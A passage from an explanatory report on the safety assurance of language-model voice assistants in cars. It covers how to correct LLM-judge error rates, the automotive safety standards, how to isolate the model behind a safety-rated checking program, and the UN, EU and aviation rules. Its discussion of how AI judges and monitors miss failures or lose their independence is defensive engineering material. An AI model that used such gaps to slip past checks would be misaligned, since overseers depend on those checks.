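The false-alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity. For example, a hypothetical judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. If 100 of 1,000 answers are failures, the judge flags 80 of them and 90 of the 900 good answers, so the measured failure rate is 17%. The formula gives (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 10%, which is the true rate.

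With the same judge, a measured failure rate of 22% would be corrected to 17%, and one of 57% to 67%. The judge overestimates low failure rates because most answers are good and each can trigger a false alarm. It underestimates rates above 33% because the failures it misses outnumber the false alarms.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which require people to grade a sample. Suppose they grade 100 failures and 100 good answers, and the judge then flags 22% of 900 new answers as failures. By Lee and colleagues' method, the corrected failure rate of 17% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, mostly because of uncertainty about false alarms. Having people grade another 200 good answers would reduce the margin to about six points.

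*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that a weak judge makes the correction unstable because the formula's denominator approaches zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge in commercial use that recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns that people found in conversations with a transaction assistant. A report of almost no failures from such a judge is not evidence that the assistant works.

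The DeepTest judge, GPT-4o-mini, also ran inside some of the assistants it graded, so it may overlook omissions that it would make itself. The organisers could test for this by having people grade a sample of answers from each model and calculating the judge's error rate for each model.

### What zero failures can prove

Suppose an assistant passes every one of n tests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

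(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, an engineer who runs n tests without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is about 1% for 300 tests. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

The rule assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use and that someone notices every failure. If a judge that catches only 80% of failures flags none in n tests, the limit becomes 3/(0.8 × n). The limit can't be calculated if the judge's sensitivity is unknown. After a change to the model, engineers have to start the count again unless they can show that the old results still apply.

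Showing that a failure is very rare takes an impractical number of tests. To show that an assistant wrongly turns off the headlights less than once in a million requests, a carmaker would need three million tests without a failure. At five seconds per test, one computer would take about 174 days to run them. Even one failure in a million requests might be too many. If four million cars, about as many as GM is equipping with Gemini, each received one request a day, that rate would mean about four failures a day.

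For the most critical functions, such as steering and braking, the car industry's main safety standard, ISO 26262, gives a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. Demonstrating this rate by driving alone would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years for one car. Engineers instead calculate hardware failure rates from those of the parts, and control software errors through the way they design, review and test the program.

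### Four safety standards

ISO is the international standards body, and UL is an American organisation that writes safety standards. Four of their documents are relevant to language models in cars:

| Standard | Danger it addresses | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018 edition) | Electronics or software that malfunctions | Risk ratings, and requirements that engineers can trace through design and testing |
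| ISO 21448 (2022) | A system that works as designed but cannot handle a situation, or that people foreseeably misuse | A search for such situations, and tests showing that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Errors by AI components | Requirements for the component and its data, test results, and monitoring in use |
| UL 4600 (2023 edition) | An autonomous vehicle operating without human supervision | A complete safety argument with an independent assessment |

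Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each possible malfunction for the severity of the injuries it could cause (1 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction could cause harm (1 to 4), and how hard it is for people to avoid that harm (1 to 3). A total of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, the strictest. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management. An engineer might rate a sudden loss of headlights on a dark road 3 for severity, 3 for exposure and 2 for controllability, for a total of 8, which is level B.

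A higher level requires more rigorous development. Engineers have to write down what the software must do, connect each requirement to part of the design, and test it. With a language model, they can't identify the weights that implement a requirement such as "never turn off the headlights while moving".

ISO 21448 fits many language-model errors better because they occur without anything breaking, as when an assistant explains cruise control but omits the weather warning. Under the standard, engineers look for triggering conditions, such as a question about driving in heavy rain, and reduce the number of unknown dangerous situations. Automated search helps because each new type of failure it finds gives engineers something specific to fix.

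ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for AI components to these two standards. Engineers have to derive safety requirements for the component and show that the training and test data cover the conditions in which it will operate. For a pedestrian detector, the data might need to include children, wheelchair users and rain at night. This is much harder to show for a general-purpose language model, because a carmaker usually has no access to the model's training data.

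UL 4600 requires a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. The manufacturer has to choose measurements that would reveal a false assumption after release. For instance, if the safety case relies on the monitor missing fewer than one blocked lane in 1,000, the manufacturer has to keep checking that rate on the road. The standard sets no minimum number of test miles. It was written for vehicles without a supervising driver, so it does not directly apply to a voice assistant in an ordinary car.

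### Keeping the model outside the safety-rated part

Developers usually satisfy ISO 26262 by making sure that no safety requirement depends on the language model. The model runs on the infotainment computer as ordinary software and can only send requests. A small program, developed to the safety level of the function it protects, decides whether to carry them out. For the headlights, that program would be level B and could run on the computer that controls the lamps, rejecting "off" whenever the car is moving. Engineers can test that rule completely, whatever the model outputs.

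The standard also requires freedom from interference, meaning that a fault in less critical software must not cause a failure in more critical software. The model must not be able to overwrite the critical program's memory, take its processor time or corrupt its messages. If the two share a computer, engineers need to give the critical program fixed memory areas and guaranteed processor time.

A similar arrangement is possible when a model plans the car's path. ISO 26262 allows engineers to split a level D requirement between two sufficiently independent parts, and one permitted split assigns all of level D to one part and only quality management to the other. The model could be the second part, as long as a runtime monitor and fallback controller meet level D on their own. This is demanding because the monitor must detect obstacles reliably without the model's help.

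The separation can fail in several ways:

- **A command has no check behind it.** Lynk & Co added its headlight rule only after the crash.
- **The protecting program relies on the model.** A monitor that takes "the road is dry" from the model's scene description is no longer independent of it.
- **An update adds a tool.** An assistant that could only control the radio may gain access to the wipers, and the original risk rating no longer applies.
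- **The driver completes the connection.** No memory protection stops a driver from following the false advice to brake when the lane change warning light comes on.

For the last of these, engineers have to treat the assistant's words as part of the design. For example, they could require it to read safety warnings directly from the manual so that the model cannot leave them out.

### The UN rules on automated driving

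On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems, as The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported. One of the two texts is a UN Regulation for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale. It is number 185 and covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which each country has to put into effect through its own rule-making, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The Straits Times' machine-written summary gives January 2027 as the starting date.

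Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, present a safety case, and monitor and report on their vehicles in use. The technical regulation calls for simulation, track tests and road tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). In a March session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the texts rely more on this kind of evidence than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

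This approach suits systems with too many possible situations for a fixed list of tests, but the result depends on how critically the authority examines the manufacturer's argument. An inspector who accepts a 90% agreement rate between a judge and human experts, without asking about the other 10%, could approve a poor test.

The rules are technology-neutral, as Siddartha Khastgir notes in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). A company that uses a vision-language-action model must therefore meet the same requirements as one that uses conventional software. The rules do not cover assisted driving, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Systems that steer while the driver supervises fall under an older text, UN Regulation 171. Neither the new rules nor Regulation 171 is about voice assistants.

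### The EU AI Act and aviation guidance

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, but most of these duties do not apply directly to cars. Article 2(2) exempts products covered by certain older safety laws, and Annex I lists the EU's vehicle approval laws among them. Articles 107 and 109 instead require the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules on AI safety components. These requirements include risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone the high-risk duties therefore makes little difference to carmakers.

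A voice assistant that only finds restaurants is probably not a safety component, so the exception does not cover it. Article 50 requires its provider to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Companies that supply general-purpose models have their own duties under the Act. An assistant that controls the headlights might count as a safety component, because its failure could injure someone. On a literal reading, it would then fall under the exception and be governed by vehicle law, which has few rules written for such assistants.

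Aviation law has a similar exception, but the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, has done more to fill the gap. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team. Developers have to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the data represent those conditions, and verify the trained model again after converting it for the aircraft's computer.

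The paper covers models trained on fixed data before they enter service. It leaves reinforcement learning, which developers use to train many language models, for later work. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on a proposal to develop formal guidance from this work. Small drones in the EU's lowest-risk category need no certification, so the guidance would have little effect on a hobby drone that takes spoken commands.

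### What a car has to record

The UN rules require a data storage system for automated driving, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs summarises a proposal of 15 May 2026 that specified images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. A car at 50 km/h covers about 97 metres in seven seconds, so the images should usually show what was in its way.

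Cars with human drivers use event data recorders, which store readings such as speed and braking from the seconds around a crash. The EU has required one in every new car sold since July 2024. UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to keep records of software versions and to assess whether an update affects any approved system. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it does not apply directly to cars because of the Act's exception for vehicles.

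None of these rules specifically requires a car to keep the driver's words, the assistant's tool call and the result of the permission check. After a crash like Lynk & Co's, an event data recorder could show the car's speed, but investigators would also need to know whether the speech recogniser misheard "reading lights", the assistant chose the wrong command, or the lamp controller failed to reject it. A carmaker can store the words, tool call and check result as a few lines of text for each command. Records of what people say in their cars are sensitive, so the carmaker should keep them only briefly unless a crash or complaint makes them necessary.
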